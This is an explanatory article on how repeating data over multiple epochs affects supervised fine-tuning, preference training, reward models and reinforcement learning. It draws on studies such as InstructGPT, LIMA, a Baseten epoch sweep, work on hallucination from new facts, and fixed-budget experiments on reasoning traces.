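# Multiple epochs in supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reward model training

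## What an epoch is after pretraining, and what gets repeated

During pretraining, a large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further, on far smaller datasets, to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. This later data is expensive because people have to write or judge it, or a stronger model has to generate it and someone has to filter the output. Developers therefore often train on the same dataset more than once. Each complete pass through the dataset is called an epoch. How many epochs help depends heavily on the kind of data. A second epoch sometimes makes the model worse, but with other data the model is still improving after several dozen.

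### The stages and their training examples

The standard sequence of stages comes from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it in three steps, each with its own dataset (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by contractors, each a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score.

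The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy (the language model being trained) generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Two later methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the policy called the reference model. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the result of that check replaces the learned score.

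| Stage | One training example | What a further epoch repeats |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and one response to imitate | The prompt and the response text |
| Reward modelling | A prompt, two responses and a label | The prompt, both response texts and the label |
| DPO | A prompt, two responses and a label | The prompt, both response texts and the label |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and a way to score responses | The prompt; the policy writes new responses |

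Current pipelines vary in size and order. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again and reinforcement learning again. Some recent pipelines end by distilling several specialist models into one.

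Developers also report stage lengths in different units. The pipeline in *WildTrace* (2026), built on the open Olmo 3 models, ran SFT for two epochs and DPO for one, then reinforcement learning for 450 steps with eight sampled responses per prompt. To convert the 450 steps into epochs, a reader needs the number of prompts in the dataset and in each step.

### Epochs and the update budget

In each gradient update, the model processes a batch of examples and the optimizer then adjusts the weights once. A run over N examples for E epochs with B examples per batch makes N × E / B updates, a total called the run's update budget.

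Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a batch size of one and allowed at most 51,200 updates. At that limit, a run can train on 51,200 examples once each or on 400 examples 128 times each. Both runs take the same number of optimizer steps, so a difference in their results reflects whether the data was fresh or repeated.

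Without that control, comparisons mislead. Suppose someone trains on 400 examples for one epoch and then for ten, and the ten-epoch model does better. It has had ten times as many updates, and 4,000 fresh examples might have helped it just as much or more. (The experiment is still useful for deciding whether to keep training when only 400 examples are available.) The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects the comparison. It usually rises briefly and then decays towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had the small final updates that a complete short run includes. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore trained every combination of dataset size and epoch count separately from the original model, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They also made each smaller dataset a subset of the next larger one, which reduces the chance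 that a smaller set does better because it happens to contain better examples.

An epoch count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model received. In InstructGPT, 16 epochs over about 13,000 demonstrations come to about 6,500 updates with a batch size of 32, which was used for the two smaller model sizes. One epoch over 33,000 ranked prompts in batches of 64 comes to a little over 500 updates.

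### Four things that can recur

"Repeating the data" can mean repeating the prompt, the response text, the preference label, or the use of a response the policy has already sampled. These are repeated in different combinations, and people often use "epoch" for all of them.

In SFT, each epoch repeats both the prompt and the response. Every pass trains the model towards the same tokens in the same order, so it can eventually memorize the text.

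Repeating a preference pair also repeats its label. The label carries very little information (which of two texts is better) and is often debatable. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Each further pass repeats the debatable labels along with the sound ones.

Response texts can also recur within a single epoch. If a contractor ranks nine responses to one prompt, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If all the pairs are shuffled into one list, the model trains on every response eight times in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

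Reinforcement learning differs from SFT because the policy writes its responses during training. InstructGPT's policies were trained for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, over about 31,000 distinct prompts. Each prompt was therefore used about eight times on average, with a new response each time. The updates don't train the policy towards a fixed response, although it can still become specialized to the prompts it sees repeatedly. Lambert writes that standard instruction tuning takes one or two epochs, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers can take hundreds or thousands over the same few data points. This comparison should be read with caution, because reinforcement-learning epochs ordinarily repeat only the prompts, while SFT epochs repeat the responses too.

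A sampled response can still be used for more than one update. Generating text is slow, so algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, can take several gradient steps on a batch of responses before the policy generates new ones. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common. A batch can also provide several steps without any response being used twice. For InstructGPT, the team split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once, so each response contributed to one of eight updates.

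The PPO literature also calls a pass over a batch of freshly sampled responses an epoch. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) lists 15 training epochs, which are passes over the prompts, and one PPO epoch per batch of responses. The passes over the prompts were incomplete, because the trainer took four batches of 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 5,000 in each epoch and dropped the remainder. An average prompt was therefore used about twelve times, not 15.

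Repetition can also come from duplicates within a file. The public prompt set for DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, contains every prompt 100 times. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports 17,391 unique prompts after removing the copies. One epoch on the original file is therefore 100 passes over the unique prompts.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

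SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens, the loss for a model with weights θ is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\right)$$

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the demonstration, given the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. Training implementations normally mask the prompt, so its tokens serve as context but add nothing to the loss, and the model learns to produce responses rather than to predict what users will ask. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the response for reasoning models as a long chain of thought followed by a final answer. The chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and the sum covers all of them.

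On a second pass, only θ changes in this formula. A token that the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.99 adds only 0.01. After enough passes, the model gives most tokens in a demonstration a high probability, so they add almost nothing, and the remaining loss comes from the tokens to which it still gives a low probability.

### Overfitting, and three measures that can disagree

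A model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training data but worsens its performance on data it has not seen. To detect this, developers hold some examples out of training and track the validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to those examples.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates overfitting with an image classifier trained on 12 noisy images. Training loss fell towards zero and training accuracy reached 100%, but validation loss reached its minimum of 0.456 at epoch 277 and rose to 0.573 by epoch 400. Pretraining text also loses value after a few passes. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), training on a small Korean web corpus gave the lowest validation loss within about five epochs.

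After pretraining, the usual rule of stopping where validation loss is lowest can fail, because validation loss, accuracy and the judged quality of the model's output may move in different directions.

A small calculation shows how. Take a held-out response of ten tokens. At an early checkpoint the model ranks nine of them first among all possible next tokens, each with probability 0.7, and gives the tenth a probability of 0.1, behind some other token. Many passes later it still ranks the same nine first, now at 0.99 each, while the tenth has fallen to 0.0001. The mean loss per token, in natural logarithms, is

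- before: (9 × 0.357 + 2.303) / 10 ≈ 0.55
- after: (9 × 0.010 + 9.210) / 10 ≈ 0.93

Validation loss has risen by more than two thirds, while accuracy has stayed at 90%. Nearly all of the later loss comes from one token. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so one confident wrong prediction can outweigh any number of small improvements on other tokens.

Whether the late checkpoint is worse depends on its use. When a model generates text by sampling from its own probabilities, the early checkpoint has a 0.7⁹ chance, about 4%, of getting all nine well-predicted tokens right, and the late one has a 0.99⁹ chance, about 91%. If the tenth token was one of several acceptable wordings, the late checkpoint probably produces better text despite its higher loss. If it was the one digit that had to be right, both checkpoints were likely to miss it, and the late one will miss it almost every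 time.

Real models show the same divergence. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes conventional language models that kept improving on multiple-choice tests during repeated pretraining while their validation loss rose. A multiple-choice score depends only on whether the correct option has a lower loss than the other options, and the gap between the correct option and the others kept widening as the absolute loss got worse.

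The rise in loss still matters to anyone who relies on the model's probabilities. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%, and long training tends to make calibration worse. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on questions whose answers the model mostly knew already, and test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. On mostly unfamiliar material, the two rose together. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same across several models, with later training adding little accuracy and a lot of calibration error.

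Judged quality is another measure, and it scores whole responses that the model writes itself. Validation loss scores one token at a time, always after a correct beginning taken from the held-out example. In an epoch sweep in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended training after about two epochs, but the judged score on the task held steady or rose through eight. That score covers only the task being trained. The paper also tracked how well the model followed general instructions, an ability that too many epochs on one task can erode.

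Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs because human ratings kept improving after validation loss started rising. They trained its reward model for only one epoch because further passes quickly overfitted it. Repetition affected the two kinds of model differently even though both started as versions of GPT-3 and were trained on data from the same team of contractors.

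## Extra passes over small instruction datasets

### InstructGPT and LIMA

InstructGPT's SFT ran for 16 epochs, although validation loss was lowest after the first. Ouyang and colleagues used a learning rate that decayed over the whole run and dropout, which slows memorization by switching off a random part of the network at each update. The later epochs raised both the reward model's scores and the human ratings for the SFT models' responses. The team chose its final SFT models by their reward-model scores on held-out prompts.

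In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA for 15 epochs on a far smaller dataset of 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Three quarters of the pairs came from community websites, and the team wrote most of the rest. At a batch size of 32, the 15 epochs come to about 470 updates, slightly fewer than InstructGPT's reward model received in its single epoch.

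Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises whenever the loss does) on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Perplexity rose during training, while ChatGPT rated the model's own responses as increasingly helpful. Instead of relying on perplexity, they chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. These prompts had no reference answers on which to compute a loss.

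Zhou and colleagues also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a format and style for its answers. If that is right, the rise in perplexity may be harmless. A model that settles into one style gives less probability to answers written in other styles, even while its own answers get better.

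LIMA is weak evidence about the number of epochs, though. Crowd workers rated its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of a LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. These comparisons test the choice of data and provide little evidence about repetition. The chosen checkpoints also came from the middle of a run in which the learning rate fell from 1e-5 to 1e-6. It was still about 7e-6 after five epochs and 4e-6 after ten, so a run that completed its decay in five or ten epochs might have given a different model.

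### A sweep with complete runs

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* avoids that problem by comparing complete runs, each with its own learning-rate warm-up and decay. Charles O'Neill, Mudith Jayasekara and Harry Partridge wrote it at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes and serves models for business customers. Their data came from four customer tasks, called support, leasing, docs and security. Average prompt length ranges from about 4,000 tokens for support to 20,000 for docs, and average response length ranges from about 130 tokens to 3,000.

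The team trained models on 5,000 examples from each task for one, two, four or eight epochs. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models of about eight billion parameters, and added the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to check the effect of size. They trained the 8B models with both full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed.

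Besides measuring validation loss, they evaluated the model's responses for task quality and general ability. GPT-5.5 graded task quality using an evaluation built with the customer. They tested general ability with IFEval, whose prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

Validation loss reached its minimum at about two epochs with both 8B models, both training methods and all four tasks. By eight epochs, the loss on the harder tasks was 40–120% above that minimum, and the 1.7B model overfitted even faster. Meanwhile, the task score held steady or rose.

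The benefit of the extra epochs is less clear. In the sweep, the judge rates the eight-epoch checkpoint at least as good as the earlier ones, but the paper concludes that task quality does not improve after about two epochs. Both could be true if some tasks improved slightly and others not at all, but neither is a strong reason to train for eight epochs.

The way the team made the data also favours long training. A model drafted each response, an evaluator graded the draft and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. The judge in the sweep applies the same criteria, so a model that memorizes these responses is memorizing text that already meets them, and the dataset contains few bad answers for repetition to reinforce. Extra epochs might stop helping sooner on demonstrations that contradict one another or that people wrote in a hurry. Baseten also has a commercial interest,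 since it works for the customers whose tasks it tested, and outsiders would find the sweep hard to repeat because the data belongs to those customers.

### Losses outside the trained task

The harm from more epochs was clearest on IFEval. When the team fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on support, its IFEval accuracy was 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the untuned model. Across the sweep, the score fell with more epochs in about half the combinations of model, method and task. It fell most steeply for tasks heavy in instructions and stayed flat, at an already low level, for tasks that mainly involve extracting information. Scores fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

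O'Neill and his co-authors attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning itself and say that further epochs add to it. That may hold on average, but it does not fit the support example, where the first two epochs caused a drop of 0.05 and the next six a further drop of 0.39.

At eight epochs, models trained on one customer task also scored below the untuned model on each of the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44. They gained 0.32 to 0.66 on the task they were trained on, except for leasing, where the untuned model was already good.

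Repetition may not explain all of this, because longer runs also spend more updates at a high learning rate before the decay brings it down. The team tested this with one model and task, Qwen3-8B on support, by training for eight epochs at a constant learning rate. Validation loss ended almost the same as with decay (0.13 against 0.14), but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39, and the task score was lower too. Both runs repeated the data equally often, so the size of the updates must account for the gap.

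This single test does not settle how much of the damage remains once the learning rate is controlled. It lacks a comparison run on 40,000 fresh examples with the same schedule as the eight-epoch run. If the IFEval score fell just as far in that run, repetition would explain little of the drop.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that point from a different setting. It pretrained its own one-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs, each time with a complete learning-rate schedule. Mathematics scores levelled off at around eight epochs, while scores on code, logic, tables and common sense peaked at two to four and then declined.

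The team then kept to one epoch and increased the number of examples from 50,000 to 400,000. Mathematics scores kept rising, while scores on the other subjects fluctuated and sometimes fell. Training on a narrow subject can therefore lower scores on other subjects even when the model sees every example only once.

Qi and colleagues followed each SFT run with reinforcement learning on separate mathematics problems. The gain from reinforcement learning shrank as SFT used more epochs or more fresh examples. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning may therefore have less reason to maximize the model's score after SFT.

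### Fresh examples or more passes

The Baseten team tested whether more data would allow longer training when a model overfits after two epochs. They trained the two 8B models with LoRA on three of the tasks, using 10,000 or 15,000 examples for one, two and four epochs. The best number of epochs barely changed. In all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset size, four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the best shorter run.

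For the same amount of training, using more distinct examples lowered the validation loss. Training on 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than training on 5,000 with twice as many passes (for instance, 10,000 seen once against 5,000 seen twice) in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Increasing the set from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average.

The second set of comparisons cannot be matched for total passes, although the paper describes both sets that way. With one, two or four epochs, runs on 10,000 examples make 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 passes over single examples. Runs on 15,000 make 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000, so the totals never match. Two models, three tasks and three epoch counts give 18 pairs, so the team probably compared runs with the same number of epochs. If so, the models trained on the larger set also received 50% more updates,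 and the 12 comparisons are the better evidence that fresh data beats repetition.

Even the results for those 12 combinations are based on validation loss, which diverged from the judge's score in the 5,000-example sweep. A model trained on a repeated dataset could have a higher validation loss and still produce equally good responses. The team graded the larger runs, but on only 50 task examples each, and the scores were noisy and sometimes highest at four epochs. The IFEval results were more consistent, though they also used only 50 prompts per checkpoint. Accuracy fell between one and four epochs in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 0.15 on average.

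There are still good reasons to prefer new examples when they are available. They cover more of what users will ask, and the loss results all favor them. The experiment does not show how much judged quality a developer would gain by paying for them.

### Choosing when to stop

Developers who relied on a single measure in the 5,000-example sweep would have stopped at very different points.

| Measure | Where it would stop training | What it misses |
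|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | About two epochs | Improvement in the responses the model writes itself |
| Task judge | Anywhere from two to eight epochs, and at eight where the score was still rising | Damage to other abilities |
| IFEval | The fewest epochs on offer, or no fine-tuning at all | Whether the model has learned the task |

The right choice depends on what the model will do. If it will perform one fixed task with the same instructions, the judge's score matters most and a drop on IFEval may be acceptable. If customers will later change the instructions, a model that scores 0.34 on IFEval is a poor choice. A simple compromise is to set a minimum IFEval score and take the checkpoint with the best task score among those that reach it. With a minimum of 0.70, the fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B support model would pass after two epochs and fail after eight.

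Validation loss is still a reasonable guide to how well a short run went, but it becomes misleading when runs differ in how often they repeat the data. The Baseten team also trained 8B models for one epoch with many learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, task and training method, runs with a lower validation loss generally got better grades from the judge (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would be perfect agreement). Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise while repetition still helped when training on long reasoning traces.

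Choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss sometimes works well. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes models for programming tasks and measures pass@100, the share of problems that at least one of 100 sampled programs solves. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, validation loss was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two and 0.501 after five. On every benchmark tested, the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best on pass@100.

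Pass@100 may track validation loss more closely than a judge's grade does. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong program gains little from 99 more attempts, and this overconfidence also raises its validation loss. However, the differences in pass@100 between epochs were small. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, pass@100 was 0.884 after one and two epochs and 0.872 after three, a gap of about one problem in a hundred.

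The same experiments show why an epoch count does not transfer from one dataset to another. When the team trained on half as many problems, which roughly halved the updates per epoch, the epoch count selected using validation loss rose from two to three on HumanEval+ and from one to two on MBPP+.

### New facts and hallucination

How much harm another pass does also depends on whether the model could already produce the facts in the responses. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by testing PaLM 2-S, a Google model, before fine-tuning. They asked each question with ten sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. If the model never produced the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

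The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When the team stopped training at the best accuracy on a development set, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs the model had learned all the facts, and the runs that included unknown facts did worse than those without them. The gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

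Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Accuracy here is the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly, N is the number of training examples, and the other two counts cover only the examples the model has learned so far. If half the training facts are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.1% once the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones. The figure drops to 36.4% once the model has learned all the facts, slightly below the 36.9% for a model that has learned none.

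The damage is easier to see on questions that the model reliably answered before fine-tuning. After training on unknown facts alone, it got 95.6% of them right at the early stopping point and only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training only on facts it already knew well did almost no harm, with 98.7% right at the early stopping point and 98.4% after 50 epochs.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but the decline started sooner. In their main experiment, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew before training peaked at 93% within one or two epochs, while it was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once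 it had learned them. Accuracy did not decline when the unknown facts were left out.

To find out why, the team invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After the model trained on a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. With a million random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points. The model learned both kinds completely, so the number of new facts cannot explain the difference.

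Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of memory. It represents each subject (here a place) by a vector k and each possible answer by a vector u. One update on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, the angle brackets are dot products, and ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities for subject j. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. The network represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there. A random identifier resembles no real city, so training on one has only a tiny effect on the model's answer for Milan.

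In the formula, as repetition makes the model confident of the new answer, ū approaches u for that answer and the change shrinks towards zero. Most of the harm therefore occurs while the model is still learning the fact, and later passes add little. For a fact the model already knows, the change is small from the first pass. The account rests on simplifying assumptions, and the team uses it to predict which facts cause more forgetting, not exact amounts.

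Stopping early does not always prevent the damage. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which every fact of one type, such as the major, was new. Accuracy on other questions of that type was about 52% lower after one epoch than with fine-tuning on known facts only, 53% lower after five and 49% lower after 20. Essentially all the harm occurred in the first epoch, even though the model had learned only about half of the new facts after three.

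The mixture of data probably explains much of the disagreement with Gekhman and colleagues, whose training sets mixed known and unknown facts. When Dang and colleagues kept known facts of the affected type in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of new facts grew. When they removed the known facts, even a small number of new ones severely reduced accuracy. They also found that training on new facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Known examples of the same type seem to preserve that attention.

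In a further experiment, the same team taught the model new facts by continued pretraining and cut the batch size from 16 to 1, which multiplies the number of updates without adding data. With a batch size of 16, accuracy on birth years was 0.56 when the new facts were birth years and 0.66 when all the facts were known. With a batch size of 1, accuracy fell to 0.02 and 0.42, respectively. One epoch with a small batch can therefore lower accuracy as much as many epochs with a larger batch might.

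Ordinary instruction data rarely consists of single facts, but its responses still contain factual claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the same rise in hallucination with long-form answers and with individual unknown claims inside instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues tested for this effect on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They stopped at four epochs, based on the share of responses that a judge preferred. By the end of training, accuracy on held-out facts was 2.6 points below the untuned model's and 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of their runs.

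Developers can remove unknown facts from the data, but they must first test the model on every fact. Dang and colleagues instead added a small amount of known material near the end of training, which restored much of the lost accuracy. If the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, developers can also train only its attention layers. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, this kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

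For models that do need the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy of the model, and then continued on the full dataset while penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. On Alpaca, the method left factual accuracy 3.1 points above the untuned model's, and the judge preferred 52.3% of its responses, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. It trains a separate model on the new facts for three epochs, and the main model queries that model.

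## Repeating a few hundred reasoning traces many times

A reasoning trace is a demonstration whose response is a long chain of thought ending in an answer. Developers usually collect traces by sampling a stronger reasoning model. Several teams have trained on small sets of traces for many epochs.

### Published recipes

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, totaling about 4.7 million tokens. They trained for five epochs with a batch size of 16. The 315 updates took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

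Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same starting model on 817 traces and reached 57.1%. Kopiczko and colleagues report that this training ran for 15 epochs. The scores of s1 and LIMO are hard to compare because Muennighoff and colleagues graded one response per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16. Even for the untuned model, the two papers' scores differ by ten points.

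Teams with more data use fewer epochs. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained for two to three epochs on a large curated set, and the Olmo 3 team trained for two epochs on more than two million examples. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, May 2026) describes SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model for olympiad problems in mathematics and physics. The team used 338,000 traces for SFT and found that four epochs were usually enough.

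| Model | Training examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 15 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| SU-01 | 338,000 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A large curated set | 2–3 |
| Olmo 3 | Over 2 million | 2 |

Training on the small sets still uses far fewer examples in total, counting repeats. Five epochs over 1,000 traces is 5,000 examples, while two epochs over Olmo 3's data is more than four million.

Li and colleagues started from a model that was already good at scientific reasoning, and training it on a new style of proof at first made it worse. They kept training to recover the lost ability, and four epochs were usually enough to recover most of it if the data mixture and learning rate were well controlled. Within each epoch, they ordered the traces from least to most likely under the original model.

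None of the s1, LIMO, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 papers isolates the effect of the number of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on their full pool of 59,000 traces, and it solved one more AIME problem than s1 (53.3% against 50.0%). The larger run took 394 GPU-hours and the smaller one 7, which is close to the ratio of the dataset sizes, so both runs probably used the same number of epochs. If so, the comparison suggests that 58,000 further traces added little even with 56 times the computation, but it does not measure the effect of training for five epochs on either set.

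Small sets also succeed partly because their traces are carefully chosen. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 traces at random instead of selecting for difficulty and variety, the trained model scored 36.7% on AIME. The starting model matters even more. Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO traces, and it reached only 10.0%.

### A comparison at a fixed update budget

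Kopiczko and colleagues ran the missing comparison in February 2026. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, all base models (models without instruction tuning). In the main experiment, the traces came from Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3. The datasets ranged from 200 to 51,200 traces and the runs from 1 to 256 epochs, within the limit of 51,200 single-trace updates described earlier. At that limit, doubling the epochs requires halving the number of distinct traces.

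The design favors the one-epoch run. Because the datasets are nested, a model trained once on 51,200 traces gets all the traces that a model trained on 400 gets, plus 50,800 others. The team also tuned the learning rate on the one-epoch run and kept it for the others, although a different rate might work better for repeated data.

They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The scores below are averages over the three benchmarks for runs that used the whole budget.

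| Model | Epochs | Distinct traces | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% |
| Olmo3-7B | 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% |
| Olmo3-7B | 128 | 400 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6,400 | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 128 | 400 | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its score when it trained on 6,400 traces eight times instead of 51,200 traces once. That increase accounts for 19.3 of the 21.6 points between its lowest and highest scores. Its score barely changed between 32 and 128 epochs, although the number of distinct traces fell from 1,600 to 400. The 128-epoch model beat the one-epoch model on every benchmark, by 12 to 26 points. Repeating traces reduces the data a developer needs but not the number of updates, which is the same in all these runs.

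Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs and lost more than half of its score by 128 epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues describe the advantage of repetition as consistent across all three models. That description fits moderate repetition but is too strong for the longest runs.

The small number of traces can't be the whole reason for the drop, because Olmo3-7B did well with 400 traces and the same number of epochs. Qwen3-4B is a smaller model and was trained at a higher learning rate, 3e-5 compared with 2e-5 for the other two. A rate that suits a single pass may be too high for 128 passes over the same text. Because both the model and the learning rate differed, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the drop.

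The training settings list a single random seed, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 0.4-point difference between 32 and 128 epochs for Olmo3-7B is not meaningful. The gap of more than 20 points between one epoch and many is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

The epoch counts also don't transfer directly to recipes with larger batches. With s1's batch size of 16, 128 epochs over 400 traces would take 3,200 updates instead of 51,200, so copying the epoch count and learning rate without the batch size would not reproduce the original training setup.

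### Stopping when the model has memorized the traces

By the usual measures the repeated runs overfitted badly. Training loss approached zero while validation loss rose. Kopiczko and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on held-out traces,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is nearly certain. For a model that splits its prediction 70–30 between two tokens, H is 0.61, and for a 99–1 split it is 0.06. Entropy fell as the number of epochs grew. The models were thus becoming more certain of continuations that differed from the held-out traces, and yet they solved more of the benchmark problems.

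Because validation loss was misleading, the team used token accuracy instead. This is the share of tokens in the training traces that the model ranks as most likely, given the correct preceding text. In all their settings, benchmark scores improved with further epochs until token accuracy came close to 100%, then levelled off. They propose training on a small set of traces, stopping once the model has nearly memorized it, and doing this before paying for more data.

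The rule is practical because the training loop already computes a prediction for every token, so recording token accuracy takes almost no extra compute. The rule also needs no held-out examples, which helps when there are only 400 traces.

Training loss would be harder to use this way because it has no clear end point. It keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of tokens it already ranks first.

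But token accuracy only indicates when more passes have stopped helping. It doesn't indicate how many traces to collect, and Kopiczko and colleagues acknowledge that the best dataset size varies with the model and the data and that they have no principled way to choose it in advance. Token accuracy of nearly 100% also doesn't show how much harm further training would do. Continuing to 128 epochs at worst wasted computation for Olmo3-7B, but it left Qwen3-4B far below its best score.

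The rule is also harder to apply to a single long run, because stopping partway skips the rest of the learning-rate decay, which every run in the experiment completed. Separate runs of 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs, each with its full decay, would match the experiment more closely, and they take little compute with a few hundred traces.

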